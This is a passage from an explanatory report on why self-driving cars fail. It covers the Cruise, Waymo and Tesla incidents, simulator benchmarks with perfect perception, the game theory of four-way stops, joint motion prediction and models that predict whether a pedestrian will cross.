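The Uber crash is weak evidence that driving involves an endless supply of situations that only general knowledge can handle. Although it is common sense that people cross roads wherever they like, jaywalking is not rare, and Uber's engineers could fix the software once they knew it didn't account for jaywalkers.

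### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

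That is true of the seconds before the Nissan hit her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' reports into a single timeline, which shows that the car made different kinds of error at different times.

The robotaxi began tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her. She walked across its lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. With 4.8 seconds to go, the robotaxi's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not take into account that the two might collide, and the robotaxi kept accelerating.

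The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Within a second, the robotaxi lost track of her, and after that it recognised her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the car did not send a braking command for another half a second, and then it was reacting to an obstacle it had not identified.

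The collision detector then registered a side impact, which the car was programmed to respond to by pulling over and coming to a safe stop, known as a minimal risk condition. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off. The pedestrian had dropped out of the lidar's view, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because a wheel was slipping.

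The car missed a collision that its own data indicated, and later failed to detect a person underneath it. A sensor aimed under the car might have prevented the dragging. A human driver would not have needed one, because a person who was in front of the car a moment ago and has disappeared must be close by. Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened.

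Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect software to track someone through such a collision, and Exponent said the car could not have predicted it. Koopman replies that a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane is already a warning, and that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. This accident supports the argument more strongly than the others considered here, because the missing inference was simple and the car already had the information it needed.

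### Waymo's poles, trucks and gates

Three of Waymo's early recalls concerned objects that its cars drove into. One followed an incident in Phoenix in December 2023, when two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards, at an angle across two lanes. In its recall of February 2024, Waymo explained that the cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because it and the tow truck pointed in different directions. The cars had detected the pickup but treated it as if it were moving under its own power. This fits the argument that reasoning is harder than perception, since the right response depended on the relation between two familiar objects.

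In May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. In its recall report, Waymo attributed the crash to software that gave the pole too low a "damage score" (an estimate of how bad hitting an object would be) and to a map that lacked the hard edge of the roadway. The software must have detected the pole to score it, so the error was one of judgement. Correcting it took better scores and a better map, but no general knowledge of the world.

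Waymo's May 2025 recall covered 1,212 cars and followed at least 16 low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's public description leaves unclear whether the cars failed to detect each barrier or detected it and misjudged it. Both are plausible. A thin chain reflects few laser pulses, whereas a closed gate is easy to detect but may block what the map shows as a road. The same question applies to Waymo's later trouble with school buses, closed lanes and floods.

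### Teslas in glare and fog

The US inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance system is much more plainly about perception. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone, because Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that the agency is looking at six more. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to its opening document (NHTSA, 2026).

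In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, conditions such as glare had degraded the cameras' view, and the system either failed to detect this or warned the driver only just before the crash. In its answers, Tesla disclosed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the software that detects degraded vision might have affected three of the nine crashes.

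The inquiry was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla with further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

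Reasoning cannot locate a vehicle that the cameras have not detected. Fog, dust and low sun are also common, so the Tesla crashes are evidence against the idea that perception is solved, at least for cars with only cameras. Waymo also uses lidar and radar, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls the combination indispensable, partly because radar works through fog and dust. The Tesla crashes still involve some misjudgement, because human drivers who can't see far ahead slow down even when they have detected nothing, knowing what might be there.

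### Planners with perfect perception

A simulator allows a cleaner test. It has the exact position and speed of everything in the scene, and researchers can give these directly to the planner. If this "privileged" planner still makes mistakes, perception cannot be the cause.

The nuPlan benchmark gives this kind of input to every planner it tests, so its scores can't show how much the input helps. Its 15-second scenes come from about 300 hours of real driving in four cities, according to *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025). CARLA, an open-source simulator, can produce camera and lidar data as well as exact positions, so researchers can use it to compare how well planners drive with each. CARLA's driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each collision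 or broken rule.

Like Atasever and colleagues, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) and *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) report such comparisons. Each row of the table gives the best score in each group, except the last two rows, where the planner's design is fixed and only its input changes.

| Study | Test | Perfect perception | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Bench2Drive, 150-metre routes | 97 | 95 |
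| Nguyen and colleagues | Longest6 v2, 2 km routes | 73 | 62 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Town13, 12 km routes, town absent from training | 36.3 | 3.5 |
| Atasever and colleagues | Average of four sets of routes | 75.1 | 53.6 |
| Atasever and colleagues | Obstacle scenarios | 35.9 | 33.7 |
| *Bench2Drive-Plan* | PLUTO planner | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| *Bench2Drive-Plan* | VAD planner | 48.8 | 44.3 |

The gap on Town13's long routes comes partly from how the score works, so it may overstate how much perception matters. Each route contains about 100 scripted scenarios, and the penalties multiply. Estimating roughly from the average penalties and distances, the privileged planner lost about 1% of its score per scenario and the sensor-based model about 3%. The sensor-based model also completed only 40% of the route, against 83% for the privileged planner.

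The planners in that study differ in more than their perception. The privileged one follows hand-written rules, knows the full route, and reacts to road users hidden from the car's sensors. The sensor-based model learned by imitating such a planner. Nguyen and colleagues modified the planner to ignore what the model's sensors would miss and to drive more cautiously where they would be unreliable. The planner's own scores hardly changed, but a model that learned from it scored 34 on Longest6 v2 instead of 23. They attribute most of the remaining gap to the limits of learning by imitation, such as small errors that build up. Better sensing also helps, as one version of their model scored 43 with cameras alone and 52 with lidar added.

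Unfamiliar surroundings cause trouble even when perception is perfect. The planner in *PlanT 2.0* (2025) learns from examples but receives exact positions, so perception errors cannot explain why its performance fell sharply when Town13 was left out of the training data.

The 21-point gap that Atasever and colleagues found comes largely from one of the four sets of routes. On that set, the best sensor-based model, TF++, scored only 2.5 and completed less than 5% of the distance. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same design on an updated version of those routes, and it completed 70%, so something may have gone wrong in the first test. On the other three sets, TF++ averages 70.6 and the best privileged planners average 76.6, a gap of 6 points.

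All eight planners did badly on the obstacle scenarios, which include roadworks, accidents, parked vehicles and opening car doors. Three privileged planners, which were given the exact positions of the obstacles, averaged between 33 and 36. That is about the same as TF++, so the exact positions did not help them decide how to get past the obstacles.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* provides the best-controlled evidence because it swaps the inputs of two existing planners. PLUTO, which normally receives exact positions, lost only 3.4 points when given features computed from camera images. VAD, which normally uses cameras, gained 4.5 points from exact positions. Still using cameras, VAD gained 12 points from changes to how it represents and learns its path and to which detections it considers. The two best camera-based models in the comparison scored 85 and 87, far ahead of every planner the paper trained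 that was given exact positions.

In easier traffic, a planner with perfect perception can drive almost perfectly. *PlanRL* (2026) reports scores close to 100% for such a "privileged" planner on NoCrash, an older CARLA benchmark.

These experiments show that bad decisions cause many failures that better perception would not prevent. They provide less evidence about reasoning in Koopman's sense, because CARLA's benchmarks contain a few dozen types of scripted scenario, and steering around a parked van takes skill but little understanding of the world. None of the experiments tests a planner that has perfect perception in an unfamiliar social situation, such as a worker's gesture contradicting the sign. The simulations also don't expose cameras to real fog or to low sun on a dirty lens, so the experiments may understate how much perception still contributes to failures on the road.

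### Is there a real boundary?

A sceptic could say that the line between perception and reasoning lies wherever engineers choose to draw it. A hand-held stop sign becomes a perception problem once someone adds it to the list of classes. "Perfect perception" in a simulator only means a perfect copy of whatever the researchers decided to list, which may not include where a pedestrian is looking. *Bench2Drive-Plan* tested whether such lists leave out something useful by adding a front-camera image to the exact positions. The image brought no consistent gain in CARLA, but three of the five planners improved on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses real images. The format of the data matters as well. Cropping the map's long lanes to the area around the car gave one privileged planner more detail about the nearby road and raised its score from 38 to 59.

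An end-to-end model may have no such list. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, with fewer, larger models. A large network may have no boundary between perception and reasoning.

The objection is right about the labels, but if every meaningful context becomes a class, developers are back to collecting an endless list. It is more useful to ask what would have corrected a given mistake. A Tesla that has not detected the car ahead in fog needs a better measurement. With the two stop signs, once the car can clearly see the hands and the foot of the pole, a sharper image doesn't help, and the car needs to know what road workers do with signs. With an end-to-end model, researchers can test what would correct a mistake by improving the sensors and the training separately and seeing which change helps.

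Waymo's system suggests that a model can be good at reasoning but poor at perception. For scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, it uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Waymo reports that these models are good at high-level reasoning but too slow to control a car and poor at judging space. A faster system therefore combines the sensor data and drives the car, using hints from the vision-language model about what the scene means.

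## What does a car have to work out at a four-way stop?

At a four-way stop, every road into the junction has a stop sign, so no driver has priority simply for being on the main road. These junctions are common in North America and are not edge cases in themselves, but they regularly produce problems that better detection doesn't solve. A robotaxi can usually detect all the other cars, because they are close and moving slowly, yet its best move depends on what their drivers are about to do.

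### The rule and its gaps

According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, the vehicle that arrives first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on its right. Pedestrians always have priority. The same rules apply when a traffic light stops working, so a power cut in San Francisco created many four-way stops at once.

A programmer could write these rules in a few lines, but they don't settle every case. Two drivers who arrive within a fraction of a second may disagree about who was first, or about what counts as being first. California gives priority to the first vehicle to arrive, whereas Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* gives it to the first to stop. A driver who rolls slowly up to the line could be first by one test and second by the other. If four cars arrive together, each has another car on its right, so the tie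 rule makes all four wait.

Many drivers also never stop. NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions with stop signs. About 24% stopped fully, nearly 71% slowed down and rolled through, and 5.5% did not stop at all. If three other drivers approached a four-way stop and each had a 24% chance of stopping fully, all three would do so only 1.4% of the time. (The real figure is probably higher, because drivers are more likely to stop when someone else is waiting.)

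Some drivers give up their turn by waving another car through. The wave overrides the normal order, but only if the other driver sees it and knows who it is for. Cyclists often balance at the line without putting a foot down, and people standing at the kerb may or may not be about to cross.

California's handbook warns drivers never to assume that others will give them the right of way. So even when a car has correctly worked out whose turn it is, it still has to judge whether the others will let it go.

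### How Google's cars began to edge forward

In a 2009 test, one of Google's cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage, according to The New York Times' *Google's Driverless Cars Run Into Problem* (2015).

Google had changed this by 2011, when Urmson and the project's head, Sebastian Thrun, showed videos of the cars at a robotics conference. The car gave way according to the rules, but if other drivers did not do the same, it edged forward to show that it was about to go. Urmson said the car could not drive in the real world without this behaviour, according to *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (2011).

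Three years later, Google's Nathaniel Fairfield explained that the cars had to be assertive, because if they always yielded, "everybody will just stomp on you all day". When it was their turn at a four-way stop, they inched forward decisively so that nobody would try to cross before them (Johnson, 2014, *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*).

The cars remained cautious in other ways, and in July 2015 Urmson called them "a little more cautious than they need to be". *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you* (Groden, 2015) reports that human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars braked unexpectedly.

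Edging forward works only if everyone interprets small movements in the same way. In Austin in 2015, a cyclist stopped at a junction just after a Google car and balanced on the pedals, rocking slightly back and forth. Each time the bicycle rolled forward, the car braked. In a forum post quoted by Digital Trends, the cyclist said this went on for about two minutes and the car never got past the middle of the junction. The car had detected the bicycle and its movement, but it responded as if the rider were setting off.

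### Tesla's rolling stops

A self-driving car can't always copy local drivers, because some of their habits are illegal. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. The function worked only if the driver had turned it on, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

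In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla decided to issue a recall and disable the function with a software update. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) covers 53,822 cars and says the company knew of no crashes connected with the function. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars over several faults in the same software, some of them at junctions. Fortune (2023) lists failure to stop completely as one of these faults.

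The rolling stop didn't help a car negotiate with other road users, because it switched off whenever any were present. It copied what most of the drivers in Connecticut did, probably with more safeguards than they used, but the law still requires a full stop. Manitoba's handbook, however, has drivers roll slowly forward to show their intent after they have stopped and given way to pedestrians. The two movements look much alike, and a car that learns from recordings of human driving could easily learn both.

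### A game for two cars

A simple game shows why cautious cars get stuck. Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same moment, and each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the first gets no penalty and the second gets a penalty of 2 for the delay. If both yield, each gets a penalty of 4, because they lose more time and still have to sort out who goes. If both go, each gets a penalty of 100. These numbers are illustrative.

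| Cost to this car | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | 100 | 0 |
| This car yields | 2 | 4 |

This car should yield if the other car is going to go, because its penalty is then 2 instead of 100. It should go if the other car is going to yield, because its penalty is then 0 instead of 4. Either car going first would be a stable outcome, but the cars are in identical positions, so nothing in the game determines which should go first.

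Without a way to decide, the best each car can do is choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other car goes. Going then costs this car 100*p* on average, and yielding costs

2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*.

The car has a reason to choose at random only if these are equal, which gives 102*p* = 4 and *p* = 4/102, or about 3.9%. This is the game's mixed equilibrium, in which neither car can do better by changing its own odds. Both cars wait (98/102)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 92% of the time, and both go about one time in 650. The average penalty for each is 3.9, nearly as bad as certain stalemate. If the cars repeated these odds every second, it would take 13 seconds on average for either to move, and in 2% of cases both would move at once.

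A convention such as "the car on the right goes first" removes the problem. One car loses 0 and the other loses 2, an average of 1, and they never collide. The convention doesn't have to be fair, as long as each driver expects the other to follow it. According to the equation, a car should go only when the chance that the other car goes is below 3.9%, so it should be at least 96% sure that the other will yield. Arriving at nearly the same time, or seeing that the other driver hasn't quite stopped, is enough to reduce its confidence below that.

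*AROW* (2023) proposes that vehicles settle the order by radio. That would make the convention explicit, but only among vehicles with the equipment. Cyclists and pedestrians would still have to rely on what they see.

A car can settle who goes first by visibly starting to move, which requires no equipment. Once it has clearly started, the other car yields, because yielding carries a penalty of 2 and a collision carries a penalty of 100. Edging forward is safer than accelerating because the first car can still stop if the other driver hasn't noticed it. If the other car stays where it is, the chance that it will go falls, perhaps from 30% to below the 3.9% threshold, and the first car can continue. If the other car moves as well, both can brake and try again.

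The game also explains Fairfield's complaint. Once drivers learn that a robotaxi always yields, they lose nothing by going, so they always go. The robotaxi loses 2 for every driver who turns up, and on a busy street it may wait a long time.

### The freezing robot

Robotics researchers found a similar stalemate in crowds of pedestrians. A typical robot predicts where each person will go and looks for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. The predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. If a person's walking speed is uncertain by 0.3 metres per second, for example, their position five seconds from now is uncertain by 1.5 metres in either direction. In a dense crowd, the areas that people might occupy soon cover every way forward, and the robot stops or makes a pointless detour. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) argues that uncertainty has little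 to do with this "freezing robot" problem.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of several people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot. Even if the robot knows exactly where each person is heading, it finds no gap and has to go around them all. A person in its place would walk towards the group and expect its members to move apart a little, which they normally do. In one of Trautman's trials in a cafeteria, the robot swerved so far to avoid people that it hit a wall, while the people there passed between one another without difficulty.

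Other people's paths depend partly on what the robot does, so it is a mistake to treat them as fixed. Trautman replaced the separate predictions with a single probability distribution over everyone's paths, including the robot's, in which each path adjusts to avoid the others. He tested this in 488 runs at a Caltech dining hall during busy periods. With nearly one person per square metre, his best version performed about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

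At a four-way stop, a planner might give each of three waiting cars a fixed 30% chance of going in the next few seconds. The chance that none of them goes is then 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 34%, far below the 96% required for the planner's own car to go. If the predictions don't change when its own car moves, the planner can't raise that 34%, and the car keeps waiting, as Google's did in 2009.

Relying on cooperation is riskier in a car than in a cafeteria, where a collision is usually only a bump. A car can still apply Trautman's result while following California's warning never to assume that others will yield, although the two seem to conflict. It can edge forward and check that the others are making room before it commits to crossing.

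### Predicting road users together

Joint prediction estimates how several road users will move in combination. Suppose two cars are waiting at a junction, and each has a 50% chance of going next. If a system predicts them separately and multiplies the results, it gets a 25% chance that both will go and a 25% chance that neither will. In reality, one nearly always goes while the other waits. A joint prediction gives almost all the probability to the two outcomes in which exactly one car goes.

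Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, describe a Waymo model that makes joint predictions in much the same way as a language model writes text. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. MotionLM does this with movements:

1. A neural network takes in the road map, the state of the traffic lights, and how each road user has moved in the past second.
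2. The model divides the next eight seconds into 16 steps of half a second. At each step, it picks one of 169 motion tokens for each road user. A token combines one of 13 values for movement along the road user's initial direction with one of 13 for movement to the side. The zero token repeats the previous step's movement, so a car moving steadily needs only a string of zeros.
3. The model draws the tokens for both road users at the same time, at random but according to the probabilities it has learned. The probabilities for the next step depend on what both have done so far. If one car has started to cross, tokens that keep the other car still become more likely.
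4. The model repeats this many times to produce different possible futures. For its best results, Waymo used up to eight separately trained copies and 512 futures from each. It then grouped similar futures into six and gave each group a probability.

In mathematical terms, the probability of a whole future is a product over time steps *t* and road users *n*:

*P*(*A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>T</sub> | *S*) = ∏<sub>t</sub> ∏<sub>n</sub> *P*(*a*<sub>t,n</sub> | *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>t−1</sub>, *S*).

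Here *S* is the scene at the start, *a*<sub>t,n</sub> is the token for road user *n* at step *t*, and *A*<sub>t</sub> is the set of all tokens at that step. Within a step, the model treats the road users as independent. Seff and colleagues justify this with the finding that drivers generally need at least half a second to lift their foot off the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes.

In 2023, MotionLM came first on Waymo's public benchmark for predicting pairs of interacting road users. It scored 0.218, against a previous best of 0.205, on the main measure, mean average precision, which rewards a model for giving high probability to what actually happened. A comparison between two versions of MotionLM is more informative about joint prediction. The two road users' predicted paths collided in 4.0% of cases when the model predicted them separately, compared with 2.9% when it predicted them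 jointly. Even with joint prediction, none of the model's six predicted futures came close enough to what the two road users did in 41% of cases, averaged over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds.

### Would they yield if the car went?

To plan with such a model, a car has to predict how others would respond to its own movements. Seff and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The first predicts a road user's next step from what the other road user has done so far. The second also uses what the other road user will do later. The second method scored better, at 0.427 against 0.410 on a variant of the main measure, but it can give dangerous answers.

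The paper's example is a robotaxi waiting behind a stopped car. In recordings, the car behind usually moves forward only when the car in front does. A model given the robotaxi's plan to move will therefore predict that the car in front moves too, which makes it look safe to drive into the space. At a four-way stop, drivers usually set off when they see the others waiting. The same kind of model could learn to predict that the others will wait whenever the robotaxi goes, so going would always look safe.

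MotionLM avoids this error by using only earlier steps. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes can still mislead it. It receives positions and speeds but no gestures, so when one driver waves another through, the data shows only one car going out of turn while the other stays still. A model could learn from this that drivers yield to cars that push in. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) combines MotionLM with a model that can interpret images, which might eventually provide the missing information about gestures.

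Later work has improved on MotionLM in other ways. *JAM* (2025) addresses poor forecasts of unlikely futures, which matter most in rare situations. It first predicts each road user's path separately, covering every type of path, and then uses these predictions to make a joint one. It outperformed the other methods in its comparison on Waymo's benchmark. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) also predicts six joint futures for two road users, as the benchmark requires. A busy four-way stop may involve four cars and several pedestrians, so the benchmark leaves much of the problem untested.

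Accurate forecasts are also only a means to good driving. Waymo's scaling research found that larger models trained with more computation did better in closed-loop tests, where a model's own choices affect what happens next. Models trained to copy human drivers still showed some unwanted behaviour. In Vanhoucke's examples, simulated cars came too close to pedestrians and to the vehicle in front, but they yielded and stopped more like human drivers after further training on which behaviours people prefer.

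### How well do the cars do?

The most direct measurements come from older self-driving cars. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues used recordings from Waymo's and Lyft's cars to study junctions with stop signs on every approach. For pairs of vehicles whose paths crossed or merged, they measured, among other things, how hard a driver would have had to brake to avoid a collision.

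The self-driving cars kept larger safety margins than human drivers. Rahmani and colleagues warn that this caution can surprise other drivers and may create danger. People behaved more consistently towards the self-driving cars than towards one another. Waymo's cars differed noticeably from Lyft's, so results for one company may not apply to another.

Waymo released its dataset in 2021, so these results may be a poor guide to its current cars, which seem to have become more assertive since. At a four-way stop with several lanes in San Francisco, a Waymo car set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Human drivers do this too, and it can be safe because the neighbouring car is already blocking the cross traffic, but it doesn't follow the handbook.

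Waymo's cars can also get stuck with one another. Carscoops describes two that touched at a junction by a dead end in San Francisco and stayed there, with a third waiting behind them, until an employee arrived to clear the scene. Two cars running the same software are similar to the identical players in the game, though the report does not establish why they stopped.

These are single incidents, and no robotaxi company appears to publish how long its cars wait at four-way stops or how often they take someone else's turn. In its simulations, *AROW* counts false starts, in which vehicles begin to move when it is unclear whose turn it is, and times how long a group of competing vehicles takes to clear the junction. Robotaxi companies could calculate both measures from the recordings their cars already make.

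## How well can a car tell what a pedestrian will do?

A person stands at a kerb, away from any crosswalk, looking at a phone as a robotaxi approaches at 40 km/h. The car's sensors can locate the person precisely, but the right speed depends on things no sensor measures, such as whether the person intends to cross.

The car has to estimate whether a pedestrian means to cross, since people also stand at kerbs to wait for a taxi or a friend. It also has to estimate whether the pedestrian has noticed it. A pedestrian who wants to cross will probably let the car pass if they have seen it, but may step out without looking if they are absorbed in a message. The car also has to predict what the pedestrian will do if it slows down. They may take this as an invitation to cross if they are paying attention, but may not notice if they are reading.

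A car can't simply wait to see whether a pedestrian will step out. If it is travelling at 40 km/h when someone steps out 10 metres ahead, and it takes half a second to react and then brakes hard (7 m/s²), it is still doing 28 km/h when it reaches them. From 25 km/h, it would stop in 7 metres.

### From video to a probability

*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a typical recent model. It uses 16 frames of video, about half a second, to estimate the probability that a particular pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later.

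1. The model receives a box around the pedestrian in each frame, along with the car's own speed. The boxes show which way the person is moving and how fast.
2. A neural network predicts where the box will be, and how fast the car will be going, over the next two seconds.
3. A second network looks at four of the images, with the past and predicted boxes drawn on them. It can pick up the person's appearance and which way they are facing.
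4. A third network works on a simple diagram of the scene, which gives the distance and angle from the pedestrian to the road, the pavement, two other pedestrians and two vehicles.
5. The last layers combine all this into one probability.

The whole process takes about 0.2 seconds on a consumer graphics card, not counting the time to detect the person. Other models also estimate the positions of the person's joints, which reveal posture. A forecasting model such as MotionLM is more directly useful to a planner, because the paths it predicts show when and where the person would be in the car's way.

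### From a probability to a speed

Suppose the planner can keep the car at 40 km/h, slow it to 25 km/h, or stop and wait. It measures every penalty in seconds of delay. The probability that the person steps out is *p*. The harm in the table is an average over all the ways the person might step out, including many in which the car could still stop in time. The numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Delay | Harm if the person steps out | Total cost if *p* = 2% | Total cost if *p* = 50% |
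|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to 40 km/h | 0 | 10,000 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Slow to 25 km/h | 2 | 500 | 12 | 252 |
| Stop and wait | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Each option's total is its delay plus *p* times its harm. Slowing is better than keeping to 40 km/h when 2 + 500*p* < 10,000*p*, or when *p* is above about 0.02% (1 in 4,750). Stopping is better than slowing when 15 < 2 + 500*p*, or when *p* is above 2.6%. The planner therefore needs to tell very small probabilities apart. Whether *p* is 60% or 90% makes no difference, because the car should stop either way.

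The value of *p* is fixed in the table, but it may depend on what the car does. If slowing encourages the person to start crossing and raises *p* from 2% to 10%, the cost of slowing rises from 12 to 52, and stopping becomes the better choice. A car that slows should therefore watch how the person responds and be ready to stop completely.

### What the datasets measure

Most research on this problem uses two collections of dashcam video from a group in Toronto. JAAD (2016) has 346 clips of 5 to 10 seconds, filmed in North America and Europe. It marks 2,786 pedestrians but labels the behaviour of only 686, and *TrajFusionNet* (2025) describes this subset as skewed towards people who are crossing or about to cross. PIE (2019) has more than six hours of driving in Toronto and 1,842 pedestrians.

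The labels in JAAD describe what people visibly did, such as walking, looking or crossing. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that PIE also separates the intention to cross from the act. To label intention, the Toronto group showed people clips, asked them whether the pedestrian wanted to cross, and averaged the answers. The group reported strong agreement among the viewers, which shows that people read the same signs in the same way, but nobody asked the pedestrians what they wanted. Most later papers use the word "intention" but predict the act of crossing, which researchers can check against the video.

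Researchers usually report AUC and F1. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen crosser above a randomly chosen non-crosser, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines precision (the share of crossing predictions that are right) with recall (the share of crossers the model finds). The table compares Landry and Akhloufi's results with those in *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026), which predicted further ahead.

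| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Seconds ahead | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and Akhloufi | PIE | PIE | 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Landry and Akhloufi | JAAD | JAAD | 1–2 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Landry and Akhloufi | Both, without car speed | PIE | 1–2 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Landry and Akhloufi | Both, without car speed | JAAD | 1–2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Vinkestijn and You | PIE | PIE | 3 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
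| Vinkestijn and You | PIE | PIE | 4 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Vinkestijn and You | PIE | JAAD | 3 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Vinkestijn and You | PIE | JAAD | 4 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Progress on PIE has been modest. PCPA, a model from 2020, reached 86% accuracy, and TrajFusionNet+ reaches 93%, but both have an AUC of 0.91. The newer model may mainly use a better threshold for predicting that a pedestrian will cross. A model trained on footage from Toronto performs close to chance on JAAD, which is a bad sign for a company that wants to start service in a new city.

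A prediction made one or two seconds ahead also comes rather late. Vinkestijn and You calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. A robotaxi reacts faster, but it still needs time to slow down gently. Four seconds before the event, movement is little help in predicting who will cross, since 38% of the people in PIE who later crossed were moving towards the road, compared with 30% of those who didn't. Head direction was more informative, as 73% of the later crossers had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of the others.

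### Vision-language models and the human driver's brakes

A vision-language model might make better use of such signs. Vinkestijn and You trained one on clips from PIE, with a prompt listing seven cues to check, including where the person was looking, whether the light was red and whether other people were crossing. When predicting three seconds ahead, it had an AUC of 0.83. TrEP, a conventional model that uses only bounding boxes and the car's speed, did better at 0.87, but combining the two raised the AUC to 0.89.

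The vision-language model, which had no training on JAAD, scored 0.63 on that dataset at four seconds, and no conventional model scored above 0.56. But the test had only 59 clips, too few to show that 0.63 is better than guessing.

The researchers then retrained the model with different cues in the prompt. A prompt with only the car's speed worked nearly as well as one with all seven cues (0.75 against 0.78 at four seconds, and 0.87 against 0.86 at two). Leaving out the head and gaze cue made almost no difference, perhaps because a distant head covered only a few pixels in the shrunken images. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) had already reported a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-4V. GPT-4V's accuracy was 54% with a simple question, 62% when the prompt also mentioned posture, and 72% when it described how the car's speed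 had changed as well.

One plausible explanation is that a human was driving the car in these videos, and people slow down for pedestrians they expect to cross. The car's speed may therefore give the model the driver's own prediction, though it may also reflect a red light. A robotaxi has no such driver. If its software relied on the car's speed, a decision to keep going would lower its estimate of the chance that the person will cross, which would make keeping going look safe. MotionLM had to be designed to avoid much the same problem.

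In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) tested newer models on night-time video, which PIE lacks. They cut 115 two-second clips from drives in six cities, each ending when the pedestrian either stepped out or might have done. Five people with driving licences were right 88% of the time on average, compared with 79% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although newer versions of both models now exist. Only 32 of the clips showed a crossing, so answering "no" every time would have scored 72%. The models had to answer for many clips in one conversation, and some of their mistakes may come from mixing up which person the question was about. Even when the human viewers predicted a crossing, the pedestrian didn't cross about a quarter of the time.

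Language models can also choose the car's action directly. In simulated encounters described in *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a general model with no training for the task avoided a collision 68% of the time. Two planners trained by trial and error avoided one 43% and 18% of the time when tested on the same unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour. The language model generalised better, but it still collided in about a third of encounters, which is far too often for practical use.

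### When hardly anyone steps out

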